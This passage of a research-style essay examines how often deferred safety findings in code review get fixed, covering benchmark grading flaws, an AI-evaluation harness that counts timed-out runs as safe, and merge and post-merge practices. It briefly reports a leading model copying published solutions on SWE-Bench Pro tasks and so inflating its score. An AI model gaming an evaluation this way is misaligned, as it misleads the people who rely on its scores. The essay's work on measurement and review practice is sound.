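The incidents are still relevant to how long a weakness can last. The earliest Anthropic incident went unnoticed for about three months, and two of the three affected organisations told the company they hadn't detected the activity either. Better triage wouldn't have helped, because there was no finding yet.

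### Why silent failures can wait

Most of the flaws above produced normal-looking results and no error message, a point Liu stresses about HAL. HAL's grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, and the system stored every ungraded conversation as a failure. One general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of them. On the tasks Liu compared, grading the rest raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for the benchmark.

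This is the reverse of the timeout flaw because it counts missing results as failures instead of successes. In both cases, readers see one plausible percentage and have no reason to ask how many runs it covers. Liu recommends publishing the graded share beside the score. The harness would then report "92% safe, 80% graded", making the 200 missing results obvious.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes an effort to convert many benchmarks to a common format. The team runs each benchmark's own correct answers through its grader. This exposed a grading script that needed eleven fixes before the correct answers got full marks. But the check can't detect a leak that lets an agent copy the answers, because the correct answers still pass. Detecting that kind of cheating would take a close look at what the agent did or a comparison with human grading.

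People also have more reason to investigate a bad result than a good one. A developer whose model fails a test unfairly will want to know why, whereas one whose model passes unfairly may never look. The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with this. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of its 731 tasks, and their categories of defect can be grouped by the effect on the score:

| Effect of the defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
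|---|---|---|
| Could fail a correct solution | 357 | 46 |
| Gave away answers or tested too little | 19 | 37 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Defects that could make a correct solution fail outnumber those that could make a task too easy by about seven to one. The first kind may simply be more common, and many of the 357 repairs were changes to grading files that may never have spoiled a result. But part of the audit looked specifically at failures, with an AI judge reading the records of four agent setups and deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault. The judge did not do the same for suspicious passes, although a separate check covered every task for leaked answers and weak tests.

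The team dropped 11% of the tasks that could fail a correct solution and 66% of those that were too easy. Most of the easy tasks had tests that checked too little, and the engineers had decided not to write new ones. Dropping such a task is a sensible way to clean up a programming benchmark, but in a safety evaluation it would stop the false passes and also leave nobody testing for the danger the task covered.

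Benchmark scores can include many false passes. While preparing the new version, the team found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results still passed once the team blocked access to GitHub. The other 114 equal about 16 percentage points on the full benchmark, and they could not be identified from the original score.

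Unlike most bug fixes, a fix to a measurement makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Liu describes a correction to τ²-bench's banking tasks that the maintainers announced properly and that made the grading more accurate. It still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the airline tasks, new grading criteria changed 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Maintainers who want a stable ranking have an understandable reason to put off such repairs, or to add a warning and leave the numbers alone, as HAL's maintainers did.

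A company that tracks its own safety scores has the same incentive. If the harness team corrected the timeout flaw by counting only finished runs, the safety score would fall from 92% to 90% even though the model hadn't changed. Someone would have to explain the drop and might have to review every earlier decision that relied on the old scores.

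## How often, then, are deferred safety findings resolved?

Developers probably fix between 20% and 60% of deferred safety findings within a few years, with 37% as a middle estimate. Nobody has measured the rate, so these figures combine research on ordinary software with some guesses. They depend most on a guess about how often developers keep a promise to fix something later.

A deferred finding can leave a code comment, a tracker issue, or only a promise in the review thread. The overall resolution rate R depends on how many findings leave each kind of record and how many of those get fixed:

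R = (share in comments × rate for comments) + (share in tracker × rate for tracker) + (share only promised × rate for promises)

For example, if a team puts half of its findings in comments and fixes 20% of those, and puts the other half in the tracker and fixes 60% of those, R is 10% + 30% = 40%. A finding with both a comment and an issue counts once, as a tracker issue.

### The rate for code comments

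The 49.1% removal rate that Selvanayagam and colleagues found in LLM software includes comments that disappeared along with the surrounding code. The usual estimate is that such cases make up 20% to 50% of removals, a range that *SATDBailiff* (2021) and other papers repeat from Zampetti and colleagues. Excluding them leaves 25% to 39% of all comments with a possible repair. But Zampetti and colleagues' own counts range from 26% to 60%, which would leave 20% to 36%.

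The 49.1% may be too high. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) traced comments through the history of individual methods and found that more than 60% were never removed. If developers remove less than 40%, applying the original discount gives at most 20% to 32%.

The estimate uses low, middle and high resolution rates of 15%, 25% and 39% for comments. The low value is based on the 14.5% rate from Wang and colleagues, which is a reasonable lower figure because their strict matching missed some repairs. The middle value is the top of the 15% to 25% range from hand-checked results, where that range meets the discounted removal rate.

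### The rate for tracker issues

In Bühlmann and Ghafari's data on security issues, the fix rate was between 46% and 62%. A newer study, Pope and Sillito's *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), suggests that a careful organisation can do better. It followed the repairs and improvements that engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, proposed after outages between 2015 and 2024. These tasks resemble deferred findings because people had agreed on the work and left it for later, but here everyone had already seen the harm in an outage.

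Wikimedia's engineers had resolved 72.6% of 810 such tasks by spring 2025, compared with 61.6% of 492 other tasks. Both figures count open tasks as unresolved. Much of the gap arose because more of the other tasks were duplicates or invalid.

Priority made a much bigger difference:

| Priority of the task | Resolved, after an outage | Resolved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88.1% | 86.8% |
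| Medium | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Low | 43.3% | 42.9% |

Low-priority tasks that came out of an outage were resolved no more often than other low-priority tasks. However, these are the priorities at the end of the study, and engineers may have downgraded some tasks because nobody was working on them. That would exaggerate the effect of priority.

The article's text describes about 65% of the low-priority tasks that followed an outage as resolved, but its table shows that 64.2% were closed and 43.3% were resolved. The two can therefore be confused even in a study that separates them.

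A flaw may also remain after its task is marked as resolved. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* describes a merged pull request in lm-evaluation-harness, a program for testing language models. Its description presents it as the fix for a numbered issue, but the author also concedes that the change leaves the underlying slowness in place. Such cases seem fairly rare. After correcting for how they chose their sample, the researchers estimate that 96% of merged pull requests described as fixing an issue really were the fix.

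For tracker issues, the estimate uses resolution rates of 45% and 55%, roughly the bottom and middle of Bühlmann and Ghafari's range, and 70%, which is the Wikimedia rate reduced slightly for false closures.

### Does anyone know how often developers keep a promise?

Apparently not. The 65 promises that Charoenwet and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found between them are still unchecked.

Developers also make such promises to AI reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* examined 470 discussions of AI review comments that developers had replied to but not marked as resolved. In 25 of them, the developer accepted the suggestion but put it off. Only four mentioned a future pull request, and the other 21 gave no timeline. One developer wrote, "yup. will revisit this when i have info about the bulk endpoints." Deferrals in general are probably less vague than those in this sample, which would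 exclude cases where a developer opened an issue and then marked the discussion as resolved, as some may do.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looks for fixes made after code written by AI agents was merged. Within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix. Researchers can therefore link a later fix to an earlier merge, but the link doesn't show that a deferred finding was resolved, because the fix may address a bug that nobody knew about at the time of the merge.

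The Wikimedia study comes closest to a direct check. Its incident reports contained 1,362 proposed actions, and 411 of them (30%) linked to no task or code change. Those 411 most resemble bare promises, but here too the records don't show how many were carried out.

The estimate therefore uses a wide range for promises. The low value is 10%, because the tidyverse maintainers say most follow-ups never happen unless the developer writes them immediately. The high value is 60%, which would make a promise to a colleague about as effective as a tracker issue. The middle value of 30% is a guess.

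### Three scenarios

There is also no good evidence on how safety findings divide among the three kinds of record, so the middle scenario divides them evenly. The high scenario puts 60% in the tracker, because about 60% of the proposed actions at Wikimedia had tasks tracking them. The low scenario assumes a team that seldom opens issues.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in code comments | 40% | 33% | 20% |
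| Fixed, of those | 15% | 25% | 39% |
| Share in the tracker | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| Fixed, of those | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Share only promised | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| Fixed, of those | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **All deferred findings fixed** | **19%** | **37%** | **62%** |

The low total, for example, is 6% from comments, 9% from the tracker and 4% from promises.

The total depends most on the rate for promises. With the other inputs held at their middle-scenario values, raising that rate from 10% to 60% raises the total from 30% to 47%. Changing only the shares, from the low scenario's to the high scenario's, raises it from 33% to 44%. Varying the rate for comments or tracker issues changes it by only about 8 points in each case. A modest count of kept promises would therefore improve the estimate much more than another study of TODO comments.

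The table doesn't show what would happen if a team moved its TODOs into the tracker, because the findings in the tracker already differ from those left as TODOs. Five of the practitioners Li and colleagues interviewed said that developers open issues for debt they plan to fix, and two said that debt the team has decided not to fix usually stays in a comment. Moving that second kind into the tracker would probably lower the tracker's fix rate.

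"Within a few years" is also vague, because follow-up periods differed across the underlying studies. A one-year rate would be lower. At Wikimedia, for example, a quarter of the closed tasks that followed an outage took more than 447 days to close.

### How much confidence does the range deserve?

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their low values or all at their high values at once, which is a reason to expect the true rate to be well inside the range. But almost none of them measure safety findings, and this could bias them all in the same direction. A credence of about 70% that the average rate in well-maintained open-source projects is between 20% and 60% seems fair, though this is a judgement rather than a statistical result.

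The Wikimedia record gives a rough idea of what a good process can achieve. If the 70% of actions with a linked record were completed at the 72.6% rate, and the other 30% at a rate between 10% and 60%, the overall rate would be 54% to 69%. Wikimedia writes formal reports after outages and gives many of the resulting tasks a high priority. A team that defers findings in a review thread, without an outage to focus its attention, will probably do worse.

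The resolution rate for safety findings could be above or below the middle of the range. Findings that someone rates as serious may be resolved as often as the high-priority tasks at Wikimedia. Silent flaws like the timeout bug seem likely to be resolved at a rate near the bottom of the range, unless the reviewer gets somebody to treat them as urgent.

### How the backlog grows

Even a team that fixes most of its findings can build up a large backlog. Suppose it defers *a* findings a month and never fixes a share *p* of them. It fixes the others at a monthly rate *m*, for an average wait of 1/*m* months. The findings it never fixes grow by *ap* every month, while those still waiting for a fix level off at *a*(1 − *p*)/*m*.

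The never-fixed findings simply add up. After *t* months there are *apt* of them.

The fixable findings arrive at a rate of *a*(1 − *p*) a month and leave at a rate of *m* times however many are open. At first there are few to fix, so their number rises. It levels off once departures match arrivals, at *a*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Adding the two groups gives the backlog, B(t):

B(t) = a[pt + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−mt))/m]

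In an invented example, a team defers 2.5 findings a month. Half are never fixed, and the rest take an average of six months to fix (*m* = 1/6). After 24 months, the team has deferred 60 findings. The 30 that will never be fixed are all still open, as are about 7 of the other 30, close to that group's ceiling of 7.5. The backlog is therefore about 37.

The team could try to improve this by fixing things twice as fast, or by halving the share that it never fixes:

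| Open findings after | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | 37 | 82 |
| Repairs twice as fast | 19 | 34 | 79 |
| Never-fixed share halved, to 25% | 17 | 26 | 49 |

Faster repair shrinks only the fixable group, which never exceeds 7.5 findings here. The never-fixed group grows by 1.25 findings a month while the team keeps working this way, so it eventually makes up nearly the whole backlog. If the team eventually fixed every finding (*p* = 0), the backlog would level off at *a*/*m*, or 15 findings, even at the original repair speed.

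A short median repair time among fixed findings is therefore weak evidence about the state of a backlog. In this example, the median would be about four months whether the team abandoned 10% of its findings or 90%.

The three scenarios give more realistic values of *p*. If the average wait is still six months, a team fixes nearly all of its fixable findings within three years, so *p* is roughly the share unresolved by then. That share is 81% in the low scenario, 63% in the middle one and 38% in the high one. Of the same 60 findings, about 51, 43 and 32, respectively, would be open after two years.

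Some of these findings may still be fixed eventually, because a team may return to old code after a scare or when it gets better tools. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) describes a sudden change in the Linux kernel, where fixes to code more than five years old rose from about 250 a month to about 1,400. Many of those fixes may concern bugs that nobody had known about, so they aren't evidence that developers went back to deferred findings. They do show that a repair rate measured in quiet years can change quickly, so a five-year backlog forecast shouldn't assume a constant *p*.

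The formula also leaves out code that the team retires. Deleting a program removes its open findings from the backlog, and a fast-changing research project could lose many findings this way.

### A study that would replace the estimate

The easiest useful step would be to check the promises that researchers have already found. Up to 46 of those 65 promises are relevant: the 23 from OpenStack and Qt, and the 23 from OpenSSL and PHP where the original change merged. All are now old enough for a fix to have arrived, but somebody would have to read the later code in each case. If developers had kept 37% of 46 promises, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which is wide but much narrower than a guess of 10% to 60%.

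Alenezi has published a protocol that could serve as a starting point for a larger study. After a trial run on 50 histories, the study would reconstruct the review histories of about 300 concerns from at least 15 Python projects. Two people would independently judge whether each concern was valid and whether it was still present in each version of the code. Someone would also write tests for 30 to 50 of the concerns.

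The protocol covers pull-request histories, but a study of deferred findings would have to follow the findings for years after the merge. It would also need a different sample, because only about 5% to 7% of the security concerns in the two earlier review studies were clear deferrals. At that rate, 300 concerns would include roughly 16 to 22 deferrals. With 20 deferred findings and a fix rate of 37%, the margin of error would run from about 16% to 58%, which is hardly narrower than the range of the present estimate.

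About 370 deferred findings would reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points. Finding that many by reading concerns at random would require reading 5,000 to 7,000 concerns. A more practical method would be to search merged reviews for phrases such as "follow-up PR" and "fix later", then read a random sample of the other reviews to estimate how many deferrals the search missed. Findings from one project tend to come from the same maintainers with the same habits, so the researchers should spread the sample over many projects and might need more than 370 findings.

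For each finding, the researchers would note the kind of record it left, its severity, and whether it had an owner, all as of the merge. Taking severity from the original review would avoid the problem in the Wikimedia data, where priorities could change while a task waited. It would also make it fairer to compare comments with tracker issues, because the researchers could compare findings that looked equally serious at the start.

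Next, someone who hasn't seen the later code would write a test that fails while the weakness is present. For the harness, the test could supply ten runs, two of which timed out, and check that the harness doesn't count those two as safe. Existing tests wouldn't be enough, because a test that already passes with the flaw in place can't show that the flaw has gone. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) found that tests covered 60.7% of the code with admitted debt in eight Java projects. But developers changed test code in only 3.4% of 5,175 debt removals, so the projects' histories seldom contain a suitable new test.

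The researchers would run their test on the code as it stood 3, 6, 12 and 24 months after the merge. Merges from 2024 already have two years of history, so nobody would have to wait for the results. Each check would have one of these outcomes:

- The weakness is fixed.
- The weakness is still present.
- The team has retired the code, and nothing else does its job.
- The test no longer fits the code, and a person has to find out where the function went.

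Findings in retired code need their own category because the danger is gone but nobody fixed it. Counting them as fixed would make the team look more diligent than it was. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier method would treat them as findings that someone might still fix, which would make the estimated share fixed too high. A better analysis would show how the shares of findings fixed, retired and still present change over time.

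A finding that passes at 6 months should stay in the study, since a later edit can bring the weakness back. Some disagreement about what counts as fixed is unavoidable. When Alenezi compared two sets of checks written separately for the same concerns, the two sets gave different results in 92 of 1,284 cases, or 7%. Asking the original reviewer would settle some of these cases, if the reviewer still remembers what the comment meant.

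## Which rules at the moment of merging raise the fix rate?

Developers seem far more likely to fix a weakness if they hear about it before the merge than after. The sharpest contrast comes from Facebook, where engineers fixed over 70% of one automatic checker's reports when it posted them during code review, but almost none when they got the reports as a list. Rules about deferring findings have much weaker support, and most are backed only by guidance.

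### The same tool, before and after the merge

Infer is a static analysis tool that looks for bugs such as memory errors and crashes. Distefano and colleagues explain in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) that Infer first ran nightly on all the code of Facebook's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

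The team then set Infer to check each change when its author submitted it for review and to post any problems as review comments. The team aimed for an average running time of 15 to 20 minutes so the comments would arrive while the author was still working on the change. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Someone who gets a report about old code has to stop their current work and remember how that code works, whereas an author in the middle of a review is already thinking about the code. The right person to fix an old bug is also hard to find, because whoever caused it may have left or moved to other work. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone who knows the code.

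The first trial was small, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if developers had fixed 2 of 25 issues, the true rate would very likely be below 30%. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned reports to the two methods at random. The nightly list covered the whole app, including old code, while the review comments normally covered only problems introduced by the new change. Old bugs have already survived testing and daily use, so they may matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a survey in which developers considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in the shared codebase. A fairer test would hold back a random half of the review comments and deliver them as tasks after the merge.

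Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a checker for Java code. Few engineers visited the dashboard that showed its nightly results. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% of those and fixed only 16%. Google later posted the warnings in code review, but dropped that system in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers distrust it. Showing warnings during review evidently doesn't help much if developers don't believe them.

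The Infer contrast probably overstates what a team would gain by refusing to defer findings that human reviewers raise. A developer who defers a finding has already seen it during review, the best time to fix it, and decided to wait, often because the repair is difficult or seems unimportant. Findings that humans defer are also fixed more often than those on Infer's nightly list, with an estimated 20% to 60% fixed eventually. But deferral creates both problems that Facebook's developers described, because the developer will have to relearn the code later and may not be around to do it.

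### A written bar for what blocks a merge

A severity bar is a written rule about which findings an author must fix before merging. An author whose change has a serious flaw must then fix it, abandon the change, or persuade the reviewer that the flaw falls below the bar. Without a severity bar, the author and reviewer negotiate each case while the author is waiting to merge.

According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an automatic check at Google may stop a program from building only if its reports are easy to understand and fix, concern correctness, and never block correct code. A check that only posts review comments can be less certain, but developers should ignore fewer than 10% of its reports. Google adopted build-stopping errors because developers had ignored warnings. Before turning on a new error, its engineers fix every existing case so that old problems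 don't break anyone's build.

Facebook uses a similar rule to prevent crashes caused by missing values in Java code. Once a file has no such problems left, engineers mark it as clean, and the system blocks any change that would introduce a new one. Facebook's *Fix Fast* reports that files not marked clean are three times as likely to cause these crashes as clean files. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, since those files may be older or more complicated.

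Google's criteria would be too narrow for human safety findings because they favour problems that are easy to detect and repair. *Lessons* acknowledges that many serious problems don't qualify. Criteria for safety findings should depend mainly on the harm a flaw could do. They should also list false assurance, because a team that blocks only crashes and security holes would let the timeout flaw through.

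No study seems to have measured how a written severity bar changes the fix rate for human findings, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a team fixes 37% of its deferred findings, and a new bar requires authors to fix a quarter of the findings they would have deferred before the merge can go ahead. If developers would otherwise have fixed 37% of that quarter, the overall fix rate rises to 53%. If those findings were more serious and developers would have fixed 60% of them anyway, the overall rate rises only to 47%.

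### Making people resolve every thread

GitHub can block a merge until every review conversation is marked resolved. This rule catches comments that the author missed, but someone can resolve a conversation with a click, without fixing the problem. GitHub's *Update conversation resolution permissions* (2018) lets the pull request's author and anyone with write access resolve conversations. OpenSSF recommends the rule but rates its absence as low severity.

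In December 2023, the maintainers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, debated a rule that blocks merging until every review comment is marked as resolved. Potiuk (2023) proposed it because he sometimes overlooked comments on his own changes. One maintainer asked what problem it solved, since people could deal with anything left over in a follow-up. Another pointed out that a maintainer could still mark everything as resolved and merge. Potiuk agreed that marking a comment as resolved shows only that someone believes the matter is settled, but he thought it valuable that nobody could skip a comment by accident. The project switched the rule on as an experiment, and Potiuk's note to contributors promised an evaluation by the end of January 2024. No evaluation seems to have been published.

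*Automated Code Review In Practice* has the best data on how people use such a rule. It studied the home-appliance company Beko, where developers had to label every comment from an AI reviewer before they could finish a pull request. They chose "Resolved" if they had made the suggested change, "Won't fix" if the suggestion was wrong or impossible, and "Closed" if they hadn't made the change for some other reason. There was no separate label for deferral, so developers would presumably have used "Closed" when they promised to fix something later.

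Authors labelled 74% of 1,408 comments "Resolved", with rates from 55% in one project to 90% in another. The researchers warn that some authors may have chosen "Resolved" without making the change, and their other figures give some reason to suspect this. About 1,040 comments had that label, but the researchers counted only 157 commits made after review comments. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, so even if each commit had addressed that many, the commits would account for only about 570 comments. This is a rough check, because the commit count may leave out some pull requests and a few commits may have addressed many comments.

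A stricter version would let only the person who raised a finding close its thread. When an Airflow maintainer asked whether the project could stop authors from closing conversations, Potiuk replied that it couldn't, so a team on GitHub may have to rely on convention. Reviewers also sometimes stop replying, and the same maintainer suggested waiting at most 48 working-day hours for them. That limit would be reasonable for ordinary comments but risky for a finding above the severity bar.

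### A second approver for each deferral

Under this rule, the author and reviewer can defer a safety-relevant finding only if a third person agrees, preferably someone who relies on the code's results. A third person has less reason to hurry than the author and reviewer, who both want to finish the review.

No one seems to have measured the effect of this rule either. Google requires only one reviewer's "looks good to me" by default, though some teams expect every reviewer to agree. Zoncolan, a tool that searches Facebook's web code for security flaws, is a partial example. When it finds a possible flaw in a new change, the security engineer on call sees the report and can comment before the merge. People act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, but sometimes they only open a task, so this isn't a fix rate.

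The extra approval could become automatic. In an Apache discussion about approving every test run by outside contributors, one developer predicted "everyone approving everything without looking" because nobody can examine the tenth version of a change as carefully as the first. That rule applied to every outside contribution, whereas a team that defers two or three safety findings a month would need only two or three extra approvals. But under a narrow rule, an author can avoid the third person by persuading the reviewer that a finding isn't safety-relevant, so someone should occasionally check the dismissed findings as well.

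### An issue with an owner and a date

Some teams allow a deferral only after the author has opened a tracker issue. phemehq's *Handling Pushback in Code Reviews*, a guide for reviewers, recommends this for problems in the surrounding code that the author can't fix now, along with assigning the issue to a developer and adding a TODO to the code. Like the tidyverse maintainers, the guide recommends fixing flaws in the change itself before the merge, except in a genuine emergency.

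Filing an issue at merge time takes a few minutes, and that is when the author can most easily describe the flaw. The issue also makes the finding visible to people who never open the affected file.

If opening an issue for each bare promise raised the fix rate for promises from the middle scenario's 30% to the tracker's 55%, the overall rate would rise from 37% to 45%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a rule can make people open issues for work they don't intend to do. During Google's week of FindBugs repairs, engineers filed 1,746 bug reports and made 640 fixes, so they fixed at most 37% of the reports that week, though they may have fixed more later.

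The owner probably matters more than the issue itself. Slides from Google list reasons why developers don't fix reported bugs, and the first is that the bug was assigned to the wrong person. Facebook found that reassignments took up nearly half of the completion time for tasks that passed through three or more owners. At the merge, the right owner is usually obvious, because the author has just written the code and agreed that it has a flaw. Bühlmann and Ghafari also found better results for assigned issues, although most of those assignees had volunteered.

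There is less evidence that setting a due date at the merge raises the fix rate. No study seems to have compared issues that differ only in whether they had one. A due date also does little unless something happens when it passes, and that depends on what the team does after the merge.

### TODOs that need an issue number or expire

A program can easily check that every new TODO contains an issue number and reject the change if one doesn't. Google has a related check for whether an employee named in a code comment still works there. These checks keep a comment connected to a task or a person, but nobody seems to have measured whether they lead to more repairs.

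The link can also break when the issue closes but the comment stays in the code. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) describes a tool that finds comments waiting for a particular issue and checks whether that issue has closed. If it has, the comment may be out of date, or the waiting work can start. The same kind of check would help if a stale bot closed the harness issue while the TODO was still in the code, because the team would see that either the comment or the closure was wrong.

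A team could go further by putting a date in each TODO and making the build fail after that date. This forces a response, but often from the wrong person, because the failure stops whoever is building the program that day, perhaps to fix something urgent. The quickest way for them to continue is to change the date. The check would also fail Google's test for build-stopping errors, since the repair may be hard and the code the developer is working on may be correct. Some of this trouble could be avoided if the check notified the TODO's owner first and then blocked only the next release of the affected part of the program.

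A check could also reject vague TODO comments. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge TODO quality, with promising results. In their data, however, developers didn't resolve clear TODOs significantly more often than vague ones.

### A test that records the flaw

The author can also commit a test that fails because of the flaw and mark the failure as expected. In pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, the marker is called "xfail". The test runs every time, and its failure doesn't block anyone's work. An unexpected pass doesn't block work by default either, but pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* describes a strict setting that makes it fail the whole test run. Whoever fixed the flaw, even by accident, then has to remove the marker, and from then on the test will fail if the flaw returns.

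The developers of the Rust programming language use this method for inputs that crash their compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In *compiletest ice tracking*, matthiaskrgr proposed a change that put these inputs in a folder where every test must crash the compiler. If an input stops causing a crash, its test fails, and the developer moves it to the ordinary tests. In its instructions, the Rust project asks contributors to put the issue number in the file's name and mention it in the pull request, so that the issue closes when the fix merges. Rust's *known_bug.rs*, a small program, checks each of these tests for a line identifying the known bug.

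Disabling a failing test works much less well. In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), Kim, Yang and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests in 15 Java projects over five years. Developers re-enabled 30% and deleted 28%, and 41% were still disabled at the end. Half of the re-enabled tests were back within 39 days, but half of those still disabled had been off for more than two years. In a sample the researchers read, developers had disabled 131 tests to hide a failure and re-enabled only about 31% of them after fixing the bug. A disabled test doesn't run, so nothing alerts the team when the bug goes away.

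A test marked as an expected failure can also mislead. Ganssle (2021), in *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, gives an example of a test that seemed to record a known bug but failed because its author had typed the wrong variable name. Pytest can require a particular type of error, which would have exposed the mistake, but Ganssle calls this a blunt tool because a test can produce the right type of error for the wrong reason.

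For the harness, the author could commit the ten-run test from the study design above. A similar test with no timeouts should pass, which would rule out a setup mistake as the cause of the ten-run test's failure. Unlike a TODO, the test would probably survive a rewrite of the grading function.

Requiring a test marked as an expected failure is the only rule here that directly checks whether a flaw is gone, but it gives nobody a reason to fix the flaw. An expected failure is designed not to raise an alert, so a team can live with one for years. Nobody seems to have measured whether deferrals with such a test get fixed more often. The better-supported reason to write one is that it prevents a finding from being closed while the flaw remains.

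### Does blocking slow people down or keep them quiet?

In the Airflow debate, one developer worried that another obstacle would lead to more unfinished pull requests. Teams also have good reasons to merge quickly, since a change that waits too long can conflict with other people's work. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the AI reviewer was introduced, though it fell by half in one of the three projects. The labelling rule came later, so these figures don't measure its effect.

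Deferring a repair also adds time. Facebook reports that engineers fix defects in minutes if they learn of them while writing the code, in hours during review, and in days once the code is in use. Some of this difference must be because defects that escape early detection are harder to fix, but even an easy bug would take longer if engineers had to relearn old code and release another version. Much of the delay in review is avoidable. Google tells reviewers to respond within one business day, and a prompt reviewer can block a change without delaying it for long.

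The worry about silence is more serious. If every objection blocks a merge, a reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a colleague may stop mentioning doubtful cases, and an author may choose a more lenient reviewer. phemehq warns that some developers complain loudly when reviews become stricter. None of these sources measures how many findings go unreported, and unreported findings could make a bad rule look good. Suppose reviewers raise 20 safety findings a month and authors fix 12 before merging, a rate of 60%. After a new rule, reviewers raise only 12 and authors fix 10. The fix rate rises to 83%, but the team fixes two fewer weaknesses a month.

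A team that introduces a blocking rule should therefore count the findings raised as well as the share fixed. It could also adapt a safeguard that Google uses for automatic checks. Developers can mark a report as "Not useful", and if these clicks exceed 10% of the "Please fix" clicks, Google switches the check off until its authors have improved it. The team could similarly review its severity bar by tracking how often people thought a finding that blocked a merge deserved to. If only severe findings block a merge, reviewers should also be less tempted to stay silent about minor ones, since raising them wouldn't hold anything up.

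### The timeout finding at the merge

Suppose the harness team's severity bar blocks any change that makes a safety score count missing results as safe. The pull request that added the time limit introduced this flaw, so the author must fix it before merging. The fix would probably take an hour, and the reviewer can speed it up by suggesting the exact change. If the team required only that threads be resolved, the author could write the TODO, mark the thread resolved and merge, and the next run would report 92%.

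Sometimes an immediate repair isn't possible. For example, the harness might be unable to tell a timeout from a refusal, which is a safe answer, until the model's supplier adds an error code. The author could then ask someone who uses the scores to approve the deferral, open an issue in their own name with a date to check on the supplier, and commit the test as a strict expected failure.

The approver should also ask for a partial repair before the merge. Even if the harness can't classify the stopped runs, it can count them and print the share of runs that were graded beside the score, as Liu recommends. This takes a few lines of code, and everyone who reads the score will see the problem until somebody fixes it.

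## Which practices after the merge keep findings from being forgotten?

Deadlines have the best evidence, at least where somebody outside the team can see whether the team met them. When a directive set dates for US government agencies to fix certain flaws, the agencies fixed more of those flaws on time than other organisations did, although nobody penalised the agencies that were late. The case for registers, expiring risk acceptances and reserved repair time rests mostly on argument. Most of the measurements concern installed software for which a patch already exists. Writing a fix is usually harder than installing one, so deadlines may be less effective for deferred review findings.

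### A deadline that ends in publication

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them privately to its maker. The maker then has 90 days to fix the flaw before Project Zero publishes the details. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero allows another 30 days for users to install it. In July 2025, the team also began announcing each report within about a week of sending it (Willis, 2025). The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end.

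A vendor can't quietly move a public disclosure deadline the way a team can move its own due date. If the vendor does nothing, its customers and attackers will learn about the flaw on a known date.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists what happened to every report from 2026. By 3 November, the deadline had passed for 46 of them. Vendors had closed 37 in time (80%) and 3 late, and 6 were still open. Fifteen of the 37 took between 70 and 90 days, while only 2 took between 50 and 69, which suggests that vendors work towards the deadline. But those 15 closures fell on eight dates, so vendors' release schedules may explain some of the bunching.

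Publicity evidently doesn't guarantee a repair, even when the people setting the deadline work for the company responsible for the repair. Five of the six overdue reports concern Google's own Android and Pixel products. Seven reports on those products had come due, and Google had closed one of them in time. For all other products, 36 of 39 reports (92%) were closed in time.

The list also counts a report as closed if the vendor marks it "Won't Fix" or "Working as Intended", so the share fixed on time could be below 80%. The list has no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Around January 2020, Security Magazine quoted a Project Zero figure of 97.7% fixed within the deadline. The 2026 rate is lower, but it is based on few reports, and one company accounts for most of the overdue ones.

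Under its 2020 policy, Project Zero added the details of an incomplete fix to the old report and set no new deadline. This kept vendors from gaining another 90 days by releasing a partial patch. Teams could usefully do the same by keeping an issue's original date when they reopen it.

The harness team could use a milder form of this policy. Within a week of the merge, it would tell everyone who relies on the scores that the scoring has a known weakness and when it expects to fix it. If it missed that date, it would tell them what the weakness was. Nobody seems to have tested this inside a company, but it would at least give these users a reason to ask about the weakness.

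### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is responsible for the security of US civilian government networks. In November 2021 it began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. A directive required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually within three weeks, and to report their progress. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the directive didn't penalise agencies that missed a deadline. Other organisations could read the list but didn't have to meet the deadlines.

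Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans to compare federal agencies with other organisations. The agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed 53.6% on time and the other organisations fixed 34.2%. Overall, organisations fixed only 40% of the listed flaws on time.

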